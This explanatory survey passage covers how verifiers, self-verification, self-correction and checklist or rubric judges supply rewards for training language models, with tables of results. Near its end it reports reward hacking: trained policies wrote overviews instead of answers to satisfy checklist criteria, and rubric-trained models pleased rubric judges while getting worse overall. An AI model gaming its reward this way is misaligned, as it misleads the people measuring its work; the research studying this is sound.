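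The researchers compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, which they checked first. Among other tests, an official verifier had to accept the reference solution and reject some other attempts. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If both verifiers pass half of the attempts, p_e is 0.5, and 90% agreement gives κ = 0.8. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error. All the agents in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

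| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.548 | 0.474 |

The last two rows are the fairest test, because the researchers developed Veritas on tasks from the other two benchmarks. With equal numbers of passes and failures, a score of 0.465 would mean agreement on only about 73% of attempts. Many of the wrong attempts were also artificial, such as a correct repair with one of its added lines deleted, so the scores are weak evidence of how Veritas would handle a policy's own mistakes, especially after that policy has been trained against Veritas. When the ordinary agents did deliver a verifier, it erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

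A generated environment can have bugs, such as failing to record an update in the database. *Agent World Model* (2026) therefore uses code to compare the database before and after an attempt, then gives the result to a language model, which also reads the transcript and makes the final decision. The model can accept a correct attempt despite a bug in the environment, but a persuasive transcript can also influence its decision.

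### The cost of a check

Comparing two small databases takes almost no computation. Most of the work is in building the environment and running the agent, which training requires anyway. Software tests need a working copy of the codebase for every attempt, and the interactive judge adds a browser session and several model calls.

An agent uses far more computation. The Qwen team's best task inspector averaged 27 turns, and the team took a majority vote of three judgements. This is practical because the inspector runs only once per task, before training. A verifier that needed 27 turns for every response would use about 27,600 turns in a single GRPO step with 1,024 responses, even without the voting. Veritas similarly limits agent use by having the agent write one program per task, which can then judge every attempt. The Qwen team's monitor also checks every attempt against its list of known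 shortcuts, while the reviewing agent, which uses more computation, reads only a sample, chosen mainly from attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.

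## Asking the model to check its own answer

Searching and running code take time, and some answers can't be checked with either. Self-verification needs no outside evidence, but its verdicts can serve as rewards only if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Working a problem backwards

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model check an answer by using it to reconstruct the question. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has than Adam. The model samples five answers, each with its own chain of thought. Some chains subtract and get 2, while others add and get 18.

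The model then restates each answer as a fact, such as "Jackie has 2 more apples than Adam", and adds it to the problem. The method hides one number at a time, written here as n, and asks the model to work it out.

| Answer restated as a fact | Hidden number | Equation | Result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackie has 2 more | 10 | n − 8 = 2 | 10 | yes |
| Jackie has 2 more | 8 | 10 − n = 2 | 8 | yes |
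| Jackie has 18 more | 10 | n − 8 = 18 | 26 | no |
| Jackie has 18 more | 8 | 10 − n = 18 | −8 | no |

The model repeats each check ten times, and the answer with the most matches is chosen. With perfect arithmetic, the right answer, 2, would score 20 and the wrong answer, 18, would score 0. In the paper's illustration, they score 4 and 1, so the model once recovered the 10 from the wrong answer. It could do this by repeating its original mistake of adding where it should subtract, which would lead it to solve n + 8 = 18 and get 10. The check is therefore better at catching occasional slips than repeated misreadings.

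Some numbers in a problem don't affect its answer. For example, one problem gives Dana's working hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday, then asks what she earned at the weekend. Friday's hours can't be recovered from her weekend pay, so the method hides each number in turn instead of picking one at random.

For questions without numbers, the model reads all the conditions together with the restated answer and judges whether they are correct, true or false. The score for an answer y is

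$$\text{Score}(y)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}\big[M_p(x-f_r+f_y)=f_r\big] & \text{hidden conditions}\\[2ex]\displaystyle\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbb{1}\big[M_p(x+f_y)=\text{True}\big] & \text{true or false}\end{cases}$$

where x is the problem, f_y is the answer restated as a fact, f_r is one of the R conditions that the method hides, and M_p is the model's reply on the p-th of P repetitions. The formula printed in the paper has the two labels swapped, although the text describes both methods correctly.

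### What the backward check added

Weng and colleagues tested two early OpenAI models on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems.

| Model and method | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001 | 13.84% | 13.92% |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.81% | 65.14% |
| code-davinci-002 with majority voting | 78.00% | 78.32% |

The weaker model gained almost nothing, probably because solving the problem backwards takes much the same skill as solving it forwards. (It did gain eight points on one other test, AQUA-RAT.)

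Majority voting samples many answers and keeps the most common one. It added 17 points on its own, and the backward check then added only 0.3. Voting may have used more samples than the check did, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But the check's small gain after voting suggests that both methods mostly remove the same errors, those that vary from sample to sample.

The researchers also looked at the 601 GSM8K questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers. Picking one of the different answers at random would have been right 35.7% of the time, and the model's single most likely response was right 53.4% of the time. The answer the check scored highest was right 58.9% of the time, so using that score as a reward would have given a wrong answer the highest reward on about 41% of these questions. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems, the answer the check scored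 highest was right 89.0% of the time.

### Answering check questions apart from the draft

The facts in a biography don't determine one another as the numbers in a word problem do. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model question its own draft in four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test its facts.
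3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

In the simplest version, called joint, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft still in the context. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a new prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so if the draft says that Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1910, the model is more likely to repeat that year when it answers a question about the prize. Without the draft, it has a better chance of giving the correct year, 1911.

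Separating the check from the original answer doesn't help if the model learned the wrong year. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about engineering questions, where a model often lacks detailed or recent information.

The table shows results for biographies by Llama 65B, an open model. The last version adds a separate prompt to compare each answer with the draft before rewriting the draft.

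| Version | Share of facts supported (FActScore) | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with a comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the comparison step added another 7.7. The model evidently missed many contradictions until prompted to look for them. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 9.3 supported facts per biography before checking and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

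Checking removed more of the correct answers when the task was to list people born in a given city. In the version that worked best on this task, wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, whereas the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The model was much better at giving a person's birthplace than at naming people born in a place.

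Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. On another set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. ChatGPT tended to answer yes whether or not the fact in the question was correct. Weng and colleagues also found that asking a model to recover hidden numbers generally worked better than asking it for true or false.

### The dispute over self-correction

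Much of the early optimism about these methods came from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument: to solve a problem, a model must find a whole chain of steps that fit together, but to check a solution, it only has to see whether each step follows.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can recognize the right answer doesn't give it in the first place. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in context. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, revision stops as soon as the answer matches the reference answer.

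| Model | First answer | After two reviews | Reference answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used reference answers to decide when to stop revising. Correct answers are then never changed and wrong ones get another try, so even random guessing would improve.

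*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes work that separates keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. If the first answers have accuracy a, and revision spoils a share b of the right answers and fixes a share f of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

If a model's first answers are 95% correct and self-correction makes 2% of those correct answers wrong, it must fix 38% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy the same. Self-correction therefore has a harder time raising accuracy as the first answers improve.

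The evidence that models got worse is stronger for some models than for others. Huang and colleagues tested every model except GPT-3.5 on 200 questions. After reviewing its answers, GPT-4 got 13 fewer right, while GPT-4-Turbo got only three fewer, or one fewer with a differently worded review prompt.

They found two other explanations for reported gains. One is that self-correction uses more responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, using nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine responses. The other is that the review prompt sometimes contains better instructions than the original. In one task, a model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts in a text, but only the review prompt made clear that it needed all of them. When they put this instruction in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction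 lowered this to 75.1%.

### GPT-4 on puzzles with exact checks

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it had to color the points of a network so that connected points had different colors. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguised the same task with unfamiliar names.

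GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again if it found a fault, up to 15 times. The last two columns come from a separate test of its verdicts.

| Task | First answer correct | After self-critique | With an exact verifier | Right solutions GPT-4 accepted | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
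| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 accepted wrong graph colorings slightly more often than right ones, so its verdicts would have been useless as a reward. They were still 72.4% accurate because most of the colorings were wrong and GPT-4 rejected nearly all of them, but rejecting every coloring would have been 76.4% accurate.

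Results on the Game of 24 are more encouraging. Self-critique failed there too, but GPT-4 accepted right solutions far more often than wrong ones. A reward only has to be higher for better responses, so a model that fails at self-correction can still provide a useful reward for its own answers. But right solutions were rare. If only 5% of solutions are right and these acceptance rates hold, about 71% of the solutions GPT-4 accepts will be wrong.

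Stechly and colleagues conclude that the details of the feedback mattered little. In graph coloring, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems when it was asked the same question 15 times and the exact verifier picked out a correct answer, slightly more than when it was told that its answer was wrong. In Blocksworld, however, the details did matter. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when told the first faulty step, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong.

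### What tool results added

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model criticize its answer with the help of a tool and then revise the answer. They also ran the procedure without the tool, so the model had to rely on its own criticism.

On factual questions from AmbigNQ, ChatGPT started with an F1 score of 64.3, which here measures word overlap with the reference answers. The score rose to 67.3 when the model criticized its own answers and to 74.9 when it could also use Google search. Over three sets of questions, the average gain was 2.3 points with self-criticism alone and 7.7 with search. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing with self-criticism alone.

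The mathematics results of Gou and colleagues give mixed support to their conclusion that outside feedback is crucial. ChatGPT wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems and at first got 72.5% right. Revising the programs with the interpreter's output raised this to 78.2%, but revising them without it still gave 77.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on the tool. The output mattered more for text-davinci-003, whose accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with it and fell to 68.3% without it.

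The largest effect was on toxic text. ChatGPT's chance of producing a toxic continuation at least once in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0% when a scoring service rated its drafts, but rose to 22.3% when ChatGPT rated them itself. The same service also graded the final texts, so the model was revising its drafts with feedback from the scorer used to evaluate it.

### When checking is easier than producing

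A program can check a graph coloring in one pass over the connections, while finding one may take a long search. Most computer scientists believe such searches are sometimes necessary, but this is the P versus NP question, which is still open. But the check is only easy for a model that does it accurately. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented connections and misstated colors, which a short Python loop would not do.

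Training can teach a model to check solutions to some problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models recognized valid cycles accurately but still couldn't produce them.

Even in principle, checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that the difference depends on how many answers are acceptable. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check other answers by comparing them with it, so producing is at least as hard as checking. As the number of acceptable answers grows, producing one gets easier, but a checker must still separate acceptable answers from nearly acceptable ones. For example, a programmer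 may find it easier to write a short working program than to rule out every bug in someone else's long one.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) explains that answering a factual question requires recalling the fact, while checking an answer may only require recognizing it. People often recognize a name in a list that they couldn't have recalled, and the birthplace questions gave Llama 65B a similar advantage. A model has no such advantage when checking means recalling the same fact, such as the year of a prize, in the same direction. For a calculation like 17 × 24, a rough estimate can rule out some wrong answers, but a full check mostly means doing the calculation again.

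*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap is especially wide in creative work, because a writer has to find something both good and new. But the judge can only estimate the quality of creative work, so choosing the piece it rates highest improves the average result without guaranteeing a good one. This probably applies to advice as well.

### Training models to check

GPT-4's failures on small puzzles are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 already review their steps before they answer, so prompting them to check their work repeats that review. In November 2026, *AhaPro* (2026) still reported that earlier research had found self-correction unreliable without outside feedback, though it also noted that models do better when told where their error is. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated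 with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models, but harder questions may cause both the longer self-correction and the lower accuracy.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions. They used GRPO to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One version learned to solve mathematics problems, and the other learned only to judge its own solutions, with rewards based on reference answers. (Training on a model's own verdicts, without reference answers, is harder.) The table shows how accurately each version judged another model's solutions.

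| Size of model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The versions trained to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve. Across six tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% when trained to judge and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the judging version used a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check. That fits the two smaller models, but in the largest one, training to solve improved judging nearly as much as training to judge did.

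Training the model to judge also made self-checking more useful alongside majority voting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, adding its own verdicts to the vote raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same step lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained to solve.

*To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) compared two ways for a model to judge its own work: reading only the final answer, or reading the full reasoning. Its nine models were all trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, but in different ways. The table shows four of them, with averages over tests of mathematics, programming, science and instruction following.

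| Training | Tasks solved | Score when judging final answers | Score when judging full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning on mathematics | 69.1% | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning on tool use | 62.0% | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning on five areas together | 72.9% | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Across the nine models, those that performed better on the task tended to be better at judging final answers (a correlation of +0.63) but worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53). Every kind of reinforcement learning raised the final-answer score above that of the fine-tuned model.

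Both correlations should be treated with caution. If the scores are plain accuracy, as the description suggests, a judge that approved every answer would score higher as the model solved more tasks. Such a judge would score 58.5 for the fine-tuned model and 72.9 for the model trained on five areas. The latter model's actual score was only one point higher than that. The improvement in judging final answers may therefore come largely from the model producing more correct answers to approve. The negative correlation also depends heavily on the model trained on five areas. Without it, the reported scores give a correlation of only about −0.35.

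That model's score dropped most on instruction following, from 80.5 when it saw only the final answer to 27.5 when it also saw the reasoning. The researchers explain that the reasoning often states a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and the judge approves the plan without noticing that the output doesn't follow it. In mathematics and programming, seeing the reasoning usually helped, because the judge could look for the faulty step. On competition mathematics, it raised the fine-tuned model's score from 72.9 to 91.8.

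The model trained on tool use was the best judge of full reasoning in all four areas. The researchers suggest that it learned to monitor its own steps because the training required it to read each tool's result before deciding what to do next.

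## Splitting a judgement into a checklist

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole response can easily miss an unmet requirement. A checklist replaces that verdict with separate yes/no questions. The earlier prompt about Paris, for example, becomes three questions, and a response that gets a yes on two of them can earn two thirds of the reward. A rubric is a checklist whose criteria have weights.

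### Who writes the criteria

Doctors wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Few training sets can draw on that much expert time, so a language model usually writes the checklists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Dash and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 only the prompt and asked for the questions that a completely correct response must satisfy. Most of its lists had five to eight items.

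A checklist written from the prompt alone may just repeat the prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by collecting responses of varying quality from smaller models and having a larger model list the ways they could fail. On 50 prompts checked by hand, these checklists scored 90 out of 100 for testing one thing at a time, compared with 68 for checklists written from the prompt alone. Policies trained with them also did better on two of three instruction-following tests, with no real difference on the third.

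### From verdicts to a reward

If J_k is 1 when the judge says that the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, the simplest reward for a list of K criteria is the plain average:

$$R_{plain} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k$$

A rubric gives each criterion a weight w_k, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

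$$R_{weighted} = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k J_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-J_k)}{\sum_{k} |w_k|}$$

so a response earns credit for what it includes and for the mistakes it avoids. An ordinary exact check is the special case of one criterion with a weight of 1.

One of Gunjal's examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 mEq but recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies the example's rubric, slightly shortened, to two invented responses. The first is thorough but recommends 500 mEq. The second gives only the formula and the right dose.

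| Criterion | Weight | Thorough, wrong dose | Brief, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | yes | no |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 2 | yes | no |
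| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | no | yes |
| **Plain average** | | 6/7 = 0.86 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| **Weighted reward** | | 18/23 = 0.78 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

(The plain average counts an avoided mistake as a criterion met.) The weights narrow the gap, but the response with the wrong dose still scores much higher. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing the rubrics that missing an "essential" criterion makes a response invalid, yet here it removes only 5/23 of the reward. A weighted sum can't make one criterion indispensable unless that criterion's weight exceeds all the others combined.

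Choosing the weights is also difficult. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts gave more weight to the less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5, playing five expert personas, judged which criteria were essential, so the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right in some of these cases.

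Negative criteria need careful wording. One in Gunjal's science set has a weight of −1 and requires that the answer not make a certain false assumption. A good answer meets that criterion, so applying the formula literally would penalize the good answer. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in training by wording such criteria positively. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead uses a separate prompt to ask the judge whether the mistake is present, then reverses the judge's answer.

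The judge can receive the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly uses a separate request for each criterion. It follows earlier work that recommends this to avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a response influences every verdict on it. Separate requests multiply the number of calls but raise the cost by much less.

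### When an average beats a single verdict

Dash and colleagues call training on the plain average Soft-RLVR and work out when it should beat training on one holistic verdict. Their target is strict success, S*, which is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. They compare the policy update from each reward with the update S* would give. For a given response, these updates differ only in the score, so it is enough to compare the scores' expected squared errors relative to S*.

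Averaging reduces the random part of the error. If the judge says yes to criterion k with probability μ_k, the variance of that verdict is μ_k(1 − μ_k), which is never more than 1/4. If the K verdicts on a response are independent, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar J) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

But averaging also gives incomplete responses a reward that strict success would deny them. For a response that fails, Dash and colleagues prove that the checklist's expected squared error is no larger than the holistic judge's if

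$$(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta^*)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1-q$$

The symbols are:

- q, the probability that the holistic judge rejects a failing response, so 1 − q is its rate of wrong acceptances
- p′, the probability that the checklist judge says yes to a criterion the response meets
- q′, the probability that it says no to a criterion the response doesn't meet
- α′ = p′ + q′ − 1, which is how much more likely a yes is when the response meets the criterion
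- Δ*, the partial credit a response deserves minus its strict score, which for a failing response is the share of criteria it meets

The expression in brackets is the failing response's expected reward. The correct reward is 0, so the square of this expression is the error due to bias, and variance adds at most 1/(4K). The right side is the holistic judge's average squared error, which is 1 − q because the squared error is 1 when the judge wrongly accepts the response and 0 when it rejects it.

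If K = 4 and p′ = q′ = 0.9, then α′ = 0.8. A response that meets three of the four criteria has Δ* = 0.75 and an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. The left side is 0.49 + 0.0625 = 0.5525, so the checklist is guaranteed to do at least as well only if the holistic judge wrongly accepts over 55% of such responses. If the response meets only one criterion, its expected reward is 0.3, the left side is 0.1525, and the threshold falls to about 15%.

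The bound is loose here. With 90% accuracy, each verdict has a variance of 0.09, so the average has a variance of 0.0225 rather than the bound's 0.0625, and the exact thresholds are about 51% and 11%. A longer checklist can't lower them below 49% and 9%, because only the variance shrinks as K grows. For a response that meets every criterion, partial credit isn't an issue, and the checklist does at least as well as the holistic judge whenever p′ is at least p, the judge's rate of accepting correct responses.

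This analysis is somewhat unfair to checklists because it counts all partial credit as error, although GRPO can learn from partial credit when every response in a group misses something. The expected rewards are also in the right order: 0.9 for a fully correct response, 0.7 for the near miss and 0.3 for the response that meets one criterion. The order is less reliable in a single comparison, where, with these error rates and independent verdicts, the near miss would outscore the correct response about 6% of the time and tie with it about 26% of the time.

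### Why correlated verdicts help less

The 1/(4K) bound fails if the verdicts tend to be wrong together, because the full formula for the variance also adds the covariance of every pair of verdicts. For example, a judge that is biased towards a confident tone may mark all four criteria as met, and the four verdicts then give little more information than one.

If every pair of verdicts has the same correlation φ and all the verdicts are equally noisy, K verdicts are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)φ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models judging the same items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, a checklist of four would be worth 1.8 independent verdicts, and the variance in the example would rise from 0.0225 to 0.049.

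Kohli measured different judges answering one question, while a checklist usually has one judge answering several. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) is closer to this case. It measured how strongly a judge's scores for separate traits of an essay were correlated after accounting for the essay's quality. The median correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, lower than for most of the human raters. If checklist verdicts were similarly correlated, four of them would be equivalent to 2.5 or 1.9 independent verdicts, so averaging would still help.

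Using a different judge for each criterion might not help much, because judges share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of two specialized judging models and found that more than 85% of ordinary language models' verdicts repeated them. If the models' errors were independent, their verdicts would have matched about half the time.

Some mistakes also come from how a criterion is worded and recur across responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of its 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Rewriting those five lines might remove such errors, which averaging won't do.

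### Training with a checklist and a fixed judge

Dash and colleagues tested Soft-RLVR on instructions that a program can check exactly, such as length limits and required keywords, but did not use the program during training. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, GPT-OSS models judged each item once, and the researchers used GRPO to train Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. They then used the program to score the trained model on IFEval, a test with the same 25 types of instruction.

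After 500 steps, the score had risen from 73.89% to 84.20% with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.00% with the 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact program's verdicts reached 88.92%. Imitating the larger GPT-OSS model by fine-tuning on its answers reached 81.93%, lower than with either checklist judge.

A second experiment varied the source of the checklists. The table gives IFEval scores after 200 steps.

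| Source of the checklist | Judge with 20 billion parameters | Judge with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true constraints stored with each prompt | 85.90% | 86.58% |

The exact program reached 87.20% at this point. With the larger judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints closes 2.6 points of the remaining gap, and replacing the judge with the program closes only another 0.6. Better checklists would therefore have helped more than a better judge. But the judge can't be too weak. When the untrained policy judged DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training left the score at 73.83%. (Soft-SVeRL, the variant in which the judge changes along with the policy, needs further safeguards.)

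The checklist mattered most with the weaker judge. Training on holistic verdicts from the 20-billion-parameter model reached 80.80%, 3.4 points below the checklist, but with the 120-billion-parameter model it reached 85.58%, slightly above the checklist's 85.00%.

Dash and colleagues see this as support for their theory, but the measured error rates fit it only partly. In holistic verdicts, the two judges wrongly accepted 34% and 29% of failing responses, far below the 55% in the example. They also correctly rejected only about 71% of unmet criteria (q′ ≈ 0.71), rather than 90%. A related condition on bias alone held for 81.5% of the responses. At the measured rates, a failing response satisfies this condition only if it meets less than a tenth of its criteria, so the condition fails wherever partial credit makes much difference. The checklists seem to have helped for a reason that is a drawback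 under the theory. Partial credit may have let the policy learn from near misses.

The checklist's clearer advantage was in recognizing correct responses. The smaller judge accepted 87% of the criteria that responses met, but only 48% of fully correct responses when it judged them as a whole. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. A judge looking at the whole response might reject a list of science fiction books because it includes *1984*, while the program checks only the length of the list and the closing phrase.

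### Rubrics for medicine and science

Code could have checked IFEval's requirements, but Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics on questions that code couldn't check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions, and separately on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best version outperformed training on the judge's direct 1-to-10 score, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test.

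In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which did better than adding up separate verdicts. Averaging therefore can't explain this result. The rubric probably helped by telling the judge what to look for.

The next table comes from a separate experiment that trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The three rubric rows use the single-score version.

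| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve. Gunjal and colleagues call even the weakest rubric significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria left it unchanged.

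GPT-4o-mini also scored the main tests on HealthBench, so some of the gain there may reflect the kind of answer it tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy.

### Combining code with a judge

Language models are unreliable at counting letters or words, so Viswanathan and colleagues used programs to help score some checklist items. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored every item 25 times from 0 to 100, and they averaged the scores. If a model was confident that code could check an item exactly, it also wrote a program to do so. The item's final score was then the average of the judge's score and the program's result, which was either 0 or 100.

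Averaging weakens a correct program, since a response that fails an exact word count can still get 50 if the judge misses the error. But it protects against a program that checks too little. In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and a response made of fragments in several languages got 100 from the program and 0 from the judge.

The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better response in each pair, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The table shows how often the model met every constraint in a prompt from FollowBench, which tests models on increasingly complicated instructions.

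| Training | All constraints | Constraints on content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Checklist, judge only | 73.8% | 55.2% |
| Checklist, programs only | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| Checklist, both | 75.3% | 66.4% |

Combining the judge with programs did best overall, but the judge alone did better on formatting (68.7% against 64.0%), where programs should help most. When training started from the plain pretrained model, adding programs lowered the overall score from 55.3% to 51.7%. The case for combining the two is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

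The paper's title also slightly overstates the results. The checklist was the only reward that improved the instruction-tuned model on all five benchmarks, but training with Skywork, a strong reward model, raised the model's AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for the checklist. Scoring with the checklist took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five judge scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

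A training run can also use both checklists and exact answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining exact rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### What the list leaves out

A checklist rewards only the qualities it lists. Early in Viswanathan's experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself, which evidently satisfied many of the criteria. The researchers then added a criterion to every list requiring a direct answer without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

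Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from a collection of medical and science rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. Only 8.6% depended on whether statements were correct or on leaving something out. An answer can meet a criterion such as "mentions the side effects of the drug" even if half the side effects it lists are invented.

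Training on such lists can make responses worse overall. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's response on 78.4%.

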